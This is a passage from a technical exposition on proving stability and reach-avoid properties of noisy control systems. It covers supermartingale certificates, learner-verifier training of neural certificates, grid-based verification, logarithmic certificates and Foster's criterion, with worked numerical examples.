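with the same w. The expected next value of x² is now 0.25x² + 1, and the drift is

0.25x² + 1 − x² = 1 − 0.75x².

This is negative only when x² is above 4/3, which means |x| above 1.155. Closer to 0, the noise adds more to V than the dynamics remove.

Choosing a different V does not help. For any classical CLF, V(x) approaches zero as x approaches 0, but the expected next value approaches the average of V(w), which is positive. The drift is therefore positive at every state close enough to 0. The controller cannot prevent this because it chooses its action before the disturbance occurs, so the action can shift the next state but cannot cancel the disturbance's spread.

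The property itself fails too, so the missing CLF is not a defect of the method. If w has a fixed distribution with variance 1, the state cannot settle at 0. Mateos-Núñez and Cortés (2015), in *pth moment noise-to-state stability of stochastic differential equations with persistent noise*, replace convergence by a bound with two parts, one that depends on the start and decays with time and one that grows with the size of the noise. For 0.5x + w the bound is exact. Each step multiplies the mean square of x by 0.25 and adds 1, so after t steps

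E[x²] = 0.25ᵗx0² + (4/3)(1 − 0.25ᵗ).

From x0 = 10, this is about 1.43 after five steps and then levels off at 4/3. If the noise had variance 4 instead of 1, the limit would be 16/3.

For the state to reach the goal, the goal has to be a neighbourhood of 0. The drift of x² suggests using an interval wider than |x| ≤ 1.155. Outside any such interval the decrease is uniform, and a wider interval gives a larger ε. The 1.155 threshold comes from the choice of x², and the system may also reach smaller intervals almost surely. With Gaussian noise, the state reaches every interval around 0, because each step has a positive chance of landing there.

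### Bounding the time

Let the goal be |x| ≤ 2. Outside it x² exceeds 4, so the drift 1 − 0.75x² is at most −2. To turn this into a bound on the hitting time T, stop the process at T or at a fixed step n, whichever comes first. Each step before the stop lowers the expected value of V by at least 2, and V cannot go below zero. Hence

0 ≤ E[V at the stop] ≤ V0 − 2E[min(T, n)].

So E[min(T, n)] is at most V0/2 for every n, and letting n grow gives E[T] ≤ V0/2. Starting from x = 10, V0 is 100, so the expected time is at most 50 steps. With ε in place of 2, the same argument gives E[T] ≤ V0/ε.

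*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) uses ranking supermartingales for neural policies partly because, unlike classical stochastic Lyapunov functions, they bound the time a system takes to stabilize. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) uses nearly the same bound, rounded up to whole steps, for robots that must estimate their position while heading for a goal.

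The bound of 50 steps is loose. Without noise, the state reaches the goal in three steps, going from 10 to 5, 2.5 and 1.25. Using |x| instead of x² gives a tighter bound. The expected next value of |x| is at most √(0.25x² + 1), so its drift outside the goal is at most √2 − 2, or about −0.59. The expected time from 10 is therefore at most 10/0.59, or about 17 steps.

We can also keep x² and use more of what it tells us. Outside the goal, 0.25x² + 1 is at most 0.5x², so V at least halves on average. Chatterjee and Lygeros call this a geometric drift condition. As long as the state has not reached the goal, 2ⁿ times V after n steps is a supermartingale that starts at 100. If the goal is still ahead after n steps, V is above 4, which gives

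P(T > n) ≤ 100/(4 × 2ⁿ) = 25/2ⁿ.

Adding up these probabilities, with 1 in place of any bound above 1, puts the expected time at no more than 6.6 steps.

The difference is even larger for rare long delays. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) states the bound that follows from uniform decrease alone, P(T ≥ t) ≤ V0/(εt). For V = x² and a start at x = 10, this bound allows up to a 50% chance of taking 100 steps or more, while the geometric bound puts that chance below 10⁻²⁸.

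The uniform decrease condition is also necessary for finite expected time if V does not have to be continuous. Take V(x) to be the expected time to the goal from x. Each step outside the goal reduces the expected remaining time by one on average, so the drift is exactly −1. The expected time is usually unknown, so this does not help find V, but it shows that a system with no such V has an infinite expected time from at least one state.

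### Reaching the goal and staying there

With Gaussian noise, the state of 0.5x + w is outside the goal |x| ≤ 2 about 8% of the time in the long run. From anywhere in the goal, the expected value of x² after one step is at most 2. The bound V0/2 then gives at most one further step on average, so the expected time until the next visit is at most two steps. The state keeps leaving the goal because Gaussian noise eventually pushes it out of any bounded set. This is why Chatterjee and Lygeros base stability on drift conditions outside a bounded set rather than on sets that the state cannot leave.

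A drift condition that applies only outside the goal cannot show that the state stays inside it. Vahs and colleagues state a theorem that the state converges to the goal almost surely if a function W is at most zero in the goal, is positive outside it, and satisfies E[W(next state)] ≤ cW(state) outside the goal for some c between 0 and 1. This conclusion does not follow without a further assumption that the state cannot leave the goal. For example, the system 0.5x + w meets the conditions with W = x² − 4 and c = 1/2, but it leaves the goal infinitely often.

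The goal of such theorems is almost sure persistence. *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016) defines a set of states as persistent if, with probability one, the system is in the set at all but finitely many steps. Ansaripour and colleagues want this property for a pendulum that a controller must swing up and keep upright despite small disturbances. They require the certificate to decrease in expectation both outside the goal and in its outer part, so that a state that leaves the goal's inner core is unlikely to leave the goal before returning to the core. However, their proof bounds only the chance of leaving the goal during one excursion from the core, and there can be infinitely many excursions.

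For example, a random walk on 0, 1, 2, … might step down with probability 0.55 and up with probability 0.45, except at 0, where it always moves to 1. With V(n) = n and the goal {0, 1, 2, 3}, it satisfies all their inequalities, yet it leaves the goal for 4 infinitely often. Stability in probability avoids this problem because it bounds the chance of *ever* leaving.

Requiring the state to stay safe forever can also be too strict when the task is only to reach a goal safely. Suppose the system 0.5x + w starts at x = 10 and states with |x| ≥ 20 are unsafe. Under Gaussian noise the state will almost surely become unsafe eventually, though it may visit the goal a huge number of times first. But x² has negative drift until the first visit, so by Ville's inequality the chance of becoming unsafe before reaching the goal is at most 100/400, or 25%. The function x⁴ also has negative drift outside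 the goal and lowers this bound to 10⁴/20⁴, about 6%. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, find the same weakness in a rule that combines a ranking supermartingale with a separate proof of permanent safety. For a bounded safe set and Gaussian noise, the rule cannot certify any probability above zero, even when the state is likely to reach its goal safely.

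### An unstable system with three zones

The noise-free system 1.2x + u, with |u| at most 1, could reach 0 from every start with |x| below 5 and from no other. Now add a disturbance w that is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5:

next x = 1.2x + u + w.

Let the goal be |x| ≤ 0.5. Once |x| ≤ 5/6, the controller can choose u = −1.2x, which makes the next state equal to w and so puts it in the goal. Repeating this choice at every step keeps the state there forever. Negative starting states are symmetric to positive ones, so we can assume x starts positive.

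**Below 2.5, the controller can reach the goal whatever the noise is.** In the worst case, w is always 0.5, and the full push u = −1 moves x to 1.2x − 0.5. This is smaller than x exactly when x < 2.5. From 2.5 − d, the next state is at most 2.5 − 1.2d, so the gap below 2.5 grows by at least 20% a step. From 2.4, the controller reaches the goal in at most 17 steps.

**Above 7.5, escape is certain.** Even with the full push and the best disturbance, w = −0.5, the next state is 1.2x − 1.5, which is larger than x when x > 7.5. From 7.5 + d the state moves to at least 7.5 + 1.2d, so its distance above 7.5 grows at every step under every policy.

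When the state is between 2.5 and 7.5, no policy can guarantee success, because there is a positive probability that a run of disturbances close enough to 0.5 will push the state past 7.5 whatever the controller does. But if the controller always applies the full push, a run of disturbances close enough to −0.5 brings the state below 2.5, from where it can reach the goal.

We can work out the odds for the full push. Write y = x − 5, so that next y = 1.2y + w. After n steps,

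y = 1.2ⁿ(y0 + w1/1.2 + w2/1.2² + … + wn/1.2ⁿ).

The sum in the brackets converges as n grows. The state falls below 2.5 if the limit is negative and escapes if it is positive. The disturbances can contribute at most 0.5 × (1/1.2 + 1/1.2² + …) = 2.5 in either direction, which gives the zone boundaries 5 − 2.5 and 5 + 2.5 again. Their contribution is usually much smaller, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. The chance of reaching the goal is 50% from x = 5, about 87% from 4.5 and about 99% from 4. No other policy does better, because under the same disturbances any weaker push leaves the state at least as far out.

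A start at 4 therefore has an excellent chance of success, but no valid certificate can prove success with probability one, because that claim is false. A certificate can prove a smaller probability. Let V be x − 2.5 above 2.5 and zero below it. For x between 10/3 and 5, the drift of V under the full push is 0.2x − 1, which is at most zero. Between 2.5 and 10/3, the cut-off at zero changes the expected next value to 0.72(x − 2.5)², which is still less than V. By Ville's inequality, the chance of getting from 4 to 5 is at most 1.5/2.5, or 60%. The remaining trajectories cannot stay between 2.5 and 5 forever, since a long enough run of low disturbances eventually takes them below 2.5. This proves success with probability at least 40%. The square of V has drift at most zero up to x = 4.9 and raises the proven probability to 61%, still well short of the true 99%.

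The property to prove must also specify the starting states. In *Some remarks on stochastic converse Lyapunov theorems*, Osinenko and Yaremenko (2025) formally define stabilisation with probability at least 1 − η as a requirement on every state. For 1.2x + u + w, no policy meets this definition for any η below 1, because every start above 7.5 fails. A useful claim for this system has to name both a region and a probability, such as certain stabilisation from below 2.5 or a 61% chance from 4. If the task demands certainty from 4, the hardware has to change. Raising the actuator limit from 1 to 2 would move the lower zone boundary from 2.5 to 7.5 and the upper one from 7.5 to 12.5.

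The boundaries are sharp only because the noise is bounded. With Gaussian noise, every state outside the goal has some chance of reaching it when the controller pushes at full strength, and some chance of escaping for good. Even a state in the goal almost surely escapes eventually, so recurrence fails under every policy, although the controller may keep the state near 0 for a very long time first.

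## Training a neural certificate and checking it

The certificates so far were functions such as x² and |x|, which a person can guess and check by hand. Guessing rarely works for a nonlinear system with several state variables and a neural network as its policy. Many researchers therefore train a second network as the certificate V. Training tests the inequalities only at sampled states, so a separate program has to check them everywhere else.

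### The learner and the verifier

The usual procedure alternates between a learner, which proposes a candidate V, and a verifier, which tries to refute it. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, traces it to counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a method that Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced for generating computer programs. It has four steps:

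1. Sample states from the region of interest and train V to satisfy the inequalities at these states.
2. Check the inequalities over the whole region.
3. If they hold everywhere, stop. V is a valid certificate.
4. Otherwise, add states where they fail to the training set and return to step 1.

Mistakes in training cannot make the result unsound, because the proof depends only on the check in step 2. That check is for a specific noise distribution and specific dynamics, so it must be repeated if either changes.

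The learner can also train a policy together with a certificate for its closed loop. Abate contrasts this with searching for a CLF and leaving the choice of action to an optimisation at run time. With a trained policy, the verifier only has to check the action that the policy takes at each state, instead of searching for a suitable one.

In Abate's version of the loop, the verifier is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any real numbers satisfy a set of formulas. It either finds a state that violates the inequality or proves that there is none. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) notes that these solvers slow down as the number of state variables grows, and that some return false counterexamples. Most work on noisy systems uses grids or boxes instead.

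### Reach-avoid supermartingales

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the certificate on which much of the later work builds. Fix a policy, a goal, a set of unsafe states and a probability p below 1. A reach-avoid supermartingale, or RASM, is a continuous function V with these properties:

- V ≥ 0 at every state;
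- V ≤ 1 at every initial state;
- V ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state;
- for one fixed ε > 0, the drift of V is at most −ε at every state outside the goal where V ≤ 1/(1 − p).

If such a V exists, the system reaches the goal before any unsafe state with probability at least p. For the proof, we stop the process as soon as the state enters the goal or V reaches 1/(1 − p). V starts at 1 or less, and until the stop it decreases in expectation at a rate of at least ε, so the expected time to the stop is at most 1/ε and the process almost surely stops. By Ville's inequality, the probability that V reaches 1/(1 − p) before the state enters the goal is at most 1 − p. All other trajectories that stop do so in the goal, and they avoid the unsafe states because V is at least 1/(1 − p) there.

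The required value on unsafe states grows quickly with p, from 10 for p = 0.9 to 100 for p = 0.99 and a million for p = 0.999999. For p = 1 it would be infinite, so a RASM can prove certainty only if there are no unsafe states. In that case, the conditions reduce to those of a ranking supermartingale.

For the system next x = 0.5x + w with Gaussian noise, x⁴ gave a lower bound of about 94% on the probability of getting from x = 10 to the goal |x| ≤ 2 before any state with |x| ≥ 20. The function x⁶ is 64 times as large at 20 as at 10, so it would raise the bound to 1 − 1/64, or 98.4%, but its drift is positive just outside the goal. Near x = 2, its value is about 64 and its expected next value is about 76. The sum x⁶ + 20x² has negative drift everywhere outside the goal and still gives a bound of 98.4%. A neural network can learn a function of this shape without anyone choosing the terms.

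Žikelić and colleagues measured how much the certificate's shape matters on a noisy pendulum. They first trained a network only to decrease until the state reaches the goal, then used its values on the initial and unsafe states to compute a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability. This bound was 47.9%, compared with 92.1% for a network trained on all the RASM conditions at once.

The definition assumes that the state cannot leave the region where V is defined. Cao and colleagues point out that many systems have no such bounded region, so the expected next value of V is undefined. One remedy is to set V to at least 1/(1 − p) outside the region as well, so that leaving it counts as a failure.

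### Training on sampled states

Before the loop starts, Žikelić and colleagues train the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 in the goal and −1 in unsafe states. In the loop, they minimise a loss with a term for each inequality. The loss penalises V for exceeding 1 at initial states and for falling below 1/(1 − p) at unsafe states. At states outside the goal, the learner estimates the expected next value of V from a sample of random disturbances, and the loss penalises an estimate that is not far enough below the current value. V needs no penalty for negative values because its output layer produces only positive numbers.

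The penalty for insufficient decrease depends on both networks, so training can reduce it by reshaping V or by changing the action so that the next states have lower values. Žikelić and colleagues tested the loop with and without policy changes, starting from policies they had deliberately undertrained. With the policy fixed, the loop found no certificate on any of three tasks. When it could also adjust the policy, it proved 96.7% on a linear system after four rounds and 80.9% on an obstacle-avoidance task after three. It still failed on the pendulum, so the loop can improve a mediocre policy but needs a reasonable one to start from.

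### Checking every state

To cover infinitely many states, the verifier checks a finite grid and bounds how much the drift can change between grid points. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy, so that, for example, V changes by at most L_V times the distance between two states. Suppose that every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. Compared with that grid point, the action then differs by at most L_πτ, the next state by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and the expected next value of V by at most L_V times that. The present value of V differs by at most L_Vτ. In total, the drift differs by at most τK, where

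K = L_V(L_f(1 + L_π) + 1).

If the drift is below −τK at every grid point, it is therefore negative at every state in between.

These constants can require a much finer grid than necessary. Consider next x = 1.2x + u + w, with w uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and the policy u = −0.7x, capped at one unit in either direction. Let the goal be |x| ≤ 0.5 and let V be |x|. For states up to |x| = 2, the drift is closest to zero at the edge of the goal, where it is −0.1875. Here L_f is 1.2, L_π is 0.7 and L_V is 1, so K is 3.04, and every state must be within about 0.06 of a grid point. But the drift changes by at most 0.75 per unit of distance, so a distance just under 0.25 would be enough. K is too large because it adds the effects of the state and the action, although the action partly cancels the state's growth. Near the goal, the closed loop halves distances, while the bound allows for doubling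 them. A grid four times finer than necessary needs four times as many points in one dimension and 256 times as many in four.

The verifier must also bound the expected next value of V, because there is usually no formula for the average output of a network over random inputs. It divides the possible disturbances into cells, finds an upper bound for V on each cell and weights these bounds by the cells' probabilities. In the example at x = 0.5, the next state is 0.25 + w and the expected next value of |x| is 0.3125. With two equal cells the bound is 0.5, the same as the current value, so it shows no decrease. Ten cells lower the bound to 0.36. In the implementation by Žikelić and colleagues, this step requires either bounded noise or noise whose components are independent.

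The bounds on each cell come from interval arithmetic, which passes ranges instead of single numbers through the network. Interval arithmetic does not account for how quantities depend on each other. If x is between 1 and 1.1, then 1.2x − 0.7x is between 0.5 and 0.55, but subtracting the two ranges separately gives 0.43 to 0.62. This extra width accumulates over many layers.

Verifiers that bound a network's output by linear functions of its input keep more of these dependencies. They work especially well for noise-free systems, where the decrease V(x) − V(g(x)) is a single computation with no average over disturbances. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) cite 2024 work by Yang and others in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* that applied efficient network verifiers to certificates for noise-free discrete-time systems. Li and colleagues use one such verifier, α,β-CROWN,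 for control. It computes linear bounds and, where these are too loose, splits the region and bounds each part separately.

When the check fails at a grid point, the candidate may still be valid. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, call a failure a hard violation if the original inequality, without the added margin, fails at the grid point itself. A hard violation refutes the candidate, and the procedure returns to the learner once the verifier finds one. Any other failure may only mean that the grid is too coarse there, so the verifier refines the grid around that point and checks again.

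### Logarithmic certificates

Higher probabilities need finer grids. V has to rise from at most 1 on the initial states to at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe ones. If these sets are a distance d apart, L_V is therefore at least

(1/(1 − p) − 1)/d.

For d = 1, this is 99 at p = 0.99 and 999,999 at p = 0.999999. V may be steepest near the unsafe states, but the check uses the same constant everywhere, including near the goal, where V is small and cannot fall by much.

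Badings and colleagues solve this by training the logarithm of a RASM. Their function V is at most 0 on initial states and at least log(1/(1 − p)) on unsafe states. Outside the goal, wherever V is below that threshold, it satisfies

log E[exp(V(next state))] ≤ V(state) − ε.

Then exp(V) is a RASM. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so for d = 1 and p = 0.999999, the smallest possible Lipschitz constant drops from 999,999 to 13.8.

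The check also becomes easier, because a small change in V changes exp(V) by a small percentage, so the margin at each grid point is proportional to the value there. In an example by Badings and colleagues with p = 0.9999, exp(V) is about 148.4 at a grid point. With their grid, a fixed margin would require the expected next value of exp(V) to be below −51.6, which is impossible for a positive function. The logarithmic check requires that value to be below 145.5. To get the same threshold with a fixed margin, the grid would have to be more than 60 times finer in each dimension.

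The logarithmic inequality is harder to satisfy than ordinary negative drift of the same V, because averaging exp(V) gives large upward jumps more weight. If V is 3 and moves to 2 with probability 0.9 and to 5 with probability 0.1, its average falls to 2.3, but log E[exp(V)] rises to about 3.07, so the condition fails. In the experiments, the benefit of smaller values outweighed this drawback.

Badings and colleagues also compute tighter bounds on Lipschitz constants. The exact constant of a network is hard to compute, and a common upper bound is the product of its layers' constants. To tighten this bound, they weight each neuron by its influence on the output and use the fact that the ReLU function is the average of x and |x|. In their example of a network with two hidden neurons, the common bound is 10 and theirs is 4, which is the exact value.

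### Certificates in continuous time

A certificate for a time-stepped model does not automatically hold for the continuous system behind it. For example, the differential equation dx/dt = −x/2 shrinks x by about 39% per unit of time, while the corresponding one-step update, x − x/2, shrinks it by 50%. Neustroev and colleagues therefore train and check certificates directly for stochastic differential equations. With one state variable, such an equation has the form

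dx = f(x)dt + g(x)dW,

where W is Brownian motion and the policy is already part of f and g. The expected rate of change of V, which replaces the one-step drift, is

GV(x) = f(x)V′(x) + ½g(x)²V″(x).

The operator G is called the infinitesimal generator. Its second term is the effect of the noise, and it can change whether a candidate V passes the check. Neustroev and colleagues give the example dx = 0.4x dt + σx dW. This system diverges without noise but converges to 0 almost surely if σ is above about 0.89. For σ = 1 and V = |x|^0.1, the first term is 0.04V and the second is −0.045V. V therefore decreases on average wherever x ≠ 0, but a check that left out the second term would reject V.

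V must now be twice differentiable, which rules out ReLU activations. The verifier divides the region into boxes and uses interval arithmetic to bound V and GV on each box. If the bounds on a box do not show that GV is negative, the verifier halves the box along every dimension and tries again. This happens often because the bounds on GV are much looser than those on V.

Neustroev and colleagues tested the method on two systems, each with two state variables. A pendulum with a neural policy needed about three verification rounds of 15 seconds each, and a two-dimensional version of the example above needed about eleven rounds of 21 seconds. Their certificates are also meant to prove that the state stays in the goal with a stated probability. The theory for this assumes that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium, but the pendulum's noise has constant strength and almost surely pushes the state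 out of any bounded goal eventually. Only the reach-avoid part of the claim can therefore hold for the pendulum.

### State dimensions and run times

Žikelić and colleagues ran the baseline experiments for RASMs in discrete time. They proved reach-avoid probabilities between 90.4% and 93.3% on three tasks with two state variables, with a limit of three hours per run. Badings and colleagues then used logarithmic certificates and tighter Lipschitz constants on the same tasks and some harder ones. The table shows the highest probability they proved for each task and the average time over ten runs.

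| Task | State variables | Probability proved | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 s |
| Four-dimensional test | 4 | 99.99% | up to 90 minutes, with success in 5 of 10 runs |

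Without either improvement, their implementation took about 12 minutes to prove 80% on the pendulum and could not prove 90% within half an hour.

The number of state variables remains the main obstacle. With 100 cells along each axis, a grid has 10,000 cells in two dimensions and 10 billion in five. Kong and colleagues reached five dimensions in continuous time in 2026 by building the check into training. They divide the region into boxes and sum the worst possible violation on each box to get the loss. A loss of zero proves that the inequalities hold throughout the region, so no separate verifier is needed. Conversely, if a network satisfies all the inequalities strictly, its loss goes to zero as the boxes shrink. To limit the number of boxes, the method splits only those with the largest violations and merges neighbours where it can. It can also train the policy alongside the certificate.

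For systems with ten or more dimensions, Kong and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical guarantee. They sample states at random, fix every layer of the network except the last, and choose the last layer's weights by linear programming. Linear programming can handle a very large number of samples. With high confidence, the inequalities then hold everywhere except on a small part of the region. The number of samples required does not grow exponentially with the dimension, whereas the number of points in a grid does.

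This guarantee is weak because every trajectory may have to pass through the small part of the region where the inequalities fail. If they fail on a thin shell around the goal, for example, every continuous trajectory starting outside the shell must cross it to reach the goal. The reach-avoid probability then has no proven lower bound, even if the shell makes up only a millionth of the region.

### Richer temporal properties

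Many tasks do not fit the reach-avoid form. A robot might have to visit a charging station repeatedly, or deliver a parcel and only then return to base. ω-regular properties cover such requirements, including any combination of "always", "eventually" and "until". Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, give the first supermartingale certificates for the whole class that can prove a property holds with a stated probability. Earlier certificates for the whole class could only prove that a property holds with probability 1.

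They first translate the property into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks progress on the task. The system satisfies the property if the automaton visits certain accepting states infinitely often. They then combine the system and the automaton into one system. The certificate for this combined system has two parts. A safety part shows that the combined state stays in some set forever with probability at least p. A liveness part shows that, almost surely, the combined state either leaves this set or visits accepting states infinitely often. Together, the two parts prove that the system satisfies the property with probability at least p.

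One of the test systems is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and has steps uniform between −2 and 1. If it ever passes 100, it stops there for good. Henzinger and colleagues prove that it visits the negative numbers infinitely often with probability at least 99.99%. The proof took 27 seconds, and times for their six properties of this walk ranged from 0.35 to 172 seconds. The walk meets the 99.99% threshold by a wide margin, since the function exp(1.5x) has negative drift below 100 and, by Ville's inequality, the chance of ever passing 100 is below 10⁻⁶³.

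These certificates are linear functions. Henzinger and colleagues report that constraint solvers had difficulty even on these small problems, and they suggest learned certificates as a next step. Their rule is also incomplete, so a property can hold even when no certificate of this form exists. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) addresses completeness for the same class of properties.

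### When the loop does not finish

Cao and colleagues note that the loop is not guaranteed to terminate and that new counterexamples do not always improve the candidate. In practice, the verifier may keep returning violating states, the loss may stop falling before it reaches zero, or the Lipschitz constants may grow faster than the grid can be refined.

All of this can happen because the property is false. For the system 1.2x + u + w, for example, even the best policy has only about a 99% probability of reaching the goal from x = 4, so every candidate RASM with p = 0.999 from there violates an inequality somewhere. The learner can repair each violation the verifier finds by putting a narrow bump or dent into V, but this makes V steeper and creates new violations nearby.

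However, steep slopes do not prove that the property is false, because a valid RASM for a high probability must also be steep. The pendulum results of Badings and colleagues show that a failed proof attempt can be misleading. Without their two improvements, the method could not prove a 90% success probability within half an hour, even though some policies for the task succeed with a probability of at least 99.9999%.

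A loss that stalls above zero doesn't show that V is invalid either, because the learner estimates expected values from randomly sampled disturbances. Žikelić and colleagues prove only that if V passes their check, its loss tends to zero as the number of sampled disturbances grows.

The relative weights of the loss terms also matter. Badings and colleagues tried two settings that differed in the weight of the decrease condition and the size of its margin. For pendulum policies trained with one reinforcement-learning algorithm, only the second setting succeeded. For policies trained with another algorithm on the harder linear system, only the first did.

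The certificate network can also be too small. Cao and colleagues searched for a RASM with p = 0.8 for a stable linear system with two state variables. A network with two hidden layers of four neurons each failed after 153 seconds, while one with eight neurons per layer succeeded in 31 seconds. On two other systems, the loop found no neural certificate at either size within ten rounds. Both systems did have certificates, since convex optimisation found polynomial ones that proved probabilities of 65% and 90% in under 20 seconds. Cao and colleagues could not say how to change the networks to make the loop succeed.

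If a system reaches its goal almost surely but takes infinitely long on average, uniform decrease is impossible, so a larger network or a better optimiser cannot help. The loop of training and checking keeps producing counterexamples, just as it does for a bad policy.

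## Goals reached with certainty but in infinite expected time

A controller can reach its goal with probability one and still take infinitely long on average. In that case, no Lyapunov function can decrease in expectation by at least a fixed amount at every step before the goal is reached. F. G. Foster found the connection between this kind of decrease and average time in a 1953 study of queues.

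### Foster's criterion

Fix a policy and let T be the first time the state is in the goal. For a nonnegative function V, let d(x) be the expected decrease of V in one step from x, so that the drift is −d(x). Suppose d is never negative outside the goal. The expected decreases before time T add up to the expected total fall of V, and V cannot fall by more than its starting value V0. Therefore

E[sum of d(state) over all steps before T] ≤ V0.

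Conversely, if the expected time to the goal is finite from every state, it is a function with drift −1. It is the smallest function with drift −1 or less, because by the bound V0/ε with ε = 1, every such function is at least as large as the expected time. A function with uniform decrease therefore exists exactly when the expected time is finite from every state.

*Complete Certificates for Long-Run Average Costs* (Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) states the criterion for Markov chains with countably many states, each reachable from every other. If V has drift at most −ε outside some finite set and a finite expected next value at each state inside it, the chain is positive recurrent, meaning that it returns to every state in finite expected time. Without the condition inside the set, a jump out of it could be so large on average that the expected return time is infinite.

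One example is a queue with one server. At each step a customer arrives with probability α, and otherwise the server finishes with one customer. If V is the number of customers, its drift is 2α − 1 whenever the queue is not empty. For α below ½, the expected time to empty a queue of n customers is n/(1 − 2α). This is 10 steps per customer for α = 0.45, 50 for α = 0.49 and 500 for α = 0.499. At α = ½ the drift is zero and no longer gives a finite bound on the expected time.

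Rafail Khasminskii proved the same equivalence for stochastic differential equations when the noise acts in every direction and the goal is bounded and open with a regular boundary. Kordabad and colleagues note this result in their paper on temporal specifications.

### The fair random walk

At α = ½, the queue length is a fair random walk, moving up or down by 1 with equal probability at each step, until the queue is empty. Suppose the walk starts at 1 and the goal is 0.

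The walk reaches 0 almost surely. For any N above 1, it eventually leaves the range between 0 and N, because sooner or later it takes N downward steps in a row. By the gambler's ruin formula, the chance of reaching N before 0 is 1/N. The walk therefore reaches 0 with probability at least 1 − 1/N for every N, so that probability must be 1.

To see that the expected time is infinite, call it h and suppose it were finite. From 2, the walk first has to get to 1, which takes h steps on average, and then to 0, which takes another h. After one step from 1, the walk is at 0 or at 2 with equal probability, so

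h = 1 + ½ × 0 + ½ × 2h = 1 + h.

No finite number satisfies this equation. By Foster's criterion, no nonnegative V decreases uniformly outside 0.

The infinite time comes from rare trips to distant states. The walk gets from 1 to a state y before reaching 0 with probability only 1/y. But once there, it visits y on average 2y times before it reaches 0, because after each visit the chance of getting to 0 without returning to y is 1/(2y). The average number of visits to y is therefore 2, however large y is, and the expected time is 2 + 2 + 2 + …

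Half of the runs end after one step. The chance of lasting more than n steps is close to √(2/(πn)) for large n, which is about 8% for 100 steps, 0.8% for 10,000 and 0.08% for a million. Capping simulated runs at 10,000 steps gives an average length of about 159 steps, and capping them at a million gives about 1,595. The average keeps growing as the cap is raised, even though more than 99% of runs reach the goal under either cap.

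*Disproving (Positive) Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Term Rewriting via Random Walks* (2026) states the general result for walks on the integers whose steps are independent draws from one distribution. If the average step is negative, the walk leaves the positive numbers in finite expected time. If the average step is zero and the walk does not stand still, it leaves them almost surely but in infinite expected time. If the average step is positive, it may stay positive forever.

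The same distinction applies to randomised programs. A program terminates almost surely if it stops with probability one, and positively almost surely if its expected running time is also finite. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2024) uses the fair walk to show that the two kinds of termination differ. A rule that requires uniform decrease is therefore sound but incomplete for almost sure reachability. Abate writes that researchers have found many sufficient rules based on supermartingales but have explored necessary ones much less.

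### A controller that only chooses the size of the steps

The fair walk has no controller, so one might hope that a better choice of actions would bring uniform decrease back. In the following system it cannot. The state is a whole number and

next x = x + u·w,

where w is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the controller chooses u from {1, 2} before it sees w. The goal is x ≤ 0. This is a gambler who stakes one or two units on a fair coin until the money is gone.

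Every policy reaches the goal almost surely, even one that uses memory or makes random choices. If the process is stopped when it reaches the goal, the state is a martingale, because each bet is fair, and it never falls below −1. A martingale that is bounded below converges almost surely to a finite limit. Until the process stops, the state moves by at least 1 at every step, so it can converge only if it reaches the goal.

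No policy reaches the goal in finite expected time. Suppose E[T] were finite for some policy and some start x0 > 0. The state changes by at most 2 per step, so its absolute value up to time T is at most x0 + 2T, which has a finite expectation. The optional stopping theorem then applies, and the expected state at time T equals x0. But the state at time T is zero or below, so its expectation cannot equal a positive x0.

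So no stochastic CLF with uniform decrease exists. If one did, the policy that picks a decreasing action at each state would reach the goal in an expected time of at most V0/ε. Training the policy together with the certificate, as many learned methods do, therefore cannot help.

The choice of action still affects how long runs take. From x = 10, about 8% of runs last more than 10,000 steps if the controller always picks u = 1, and about 4% if it always picks u = 2. The controller can change the spread of the next state but not its average. If w were −1 with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5, V = x would fall by at least 0.1 per step on average, and the expected time to reach the goal from x = 10 would be at most about 100 steps.

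The limit on u is also essential. Without it, a gambler can stake everything at each step and finish after two steps on average. Any fixed limit makes the expected time infinite again, by the same proof, but it may affect very few runs. Suppose the gambler starts with one unit, may stake any whole amount up to 2²⁰, about a million, and stakes everything while that is allowed. The chance of still playing after 21 steps is 1 in 2²¹, or about one in two million. Only those rare runs make the expected time infinite. An infinite expected time rules out a kind of certificate but does not by itself make a controller bad.

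A different problem arises if an opponent picks the actions, so that V has to decrease under all of them. Suppose a counter starts at 1, and at each step the opponent can either toss a coin or start a countdown. Tails ends the run and heads multiplies the counter by 4. A countdown lasts as many steps as the counter shows and then ends the run. If the opponent plans to start the countdown after k heads, the run reaches it with probability 1/2ᵏ and the countdown takes 4ᵏ steps, which adds 2ᵏ steps to the expected time. Every such plan has a finite expected time, but no single bound covers all k. If V decreased by at least ε in expectation under every action, V0/ε would be such a bound, so no such V exists. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana therefore distinguish programs whose expected time is finite under each plan from programs with one bound for all plans.

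### A decrease that fades with distance

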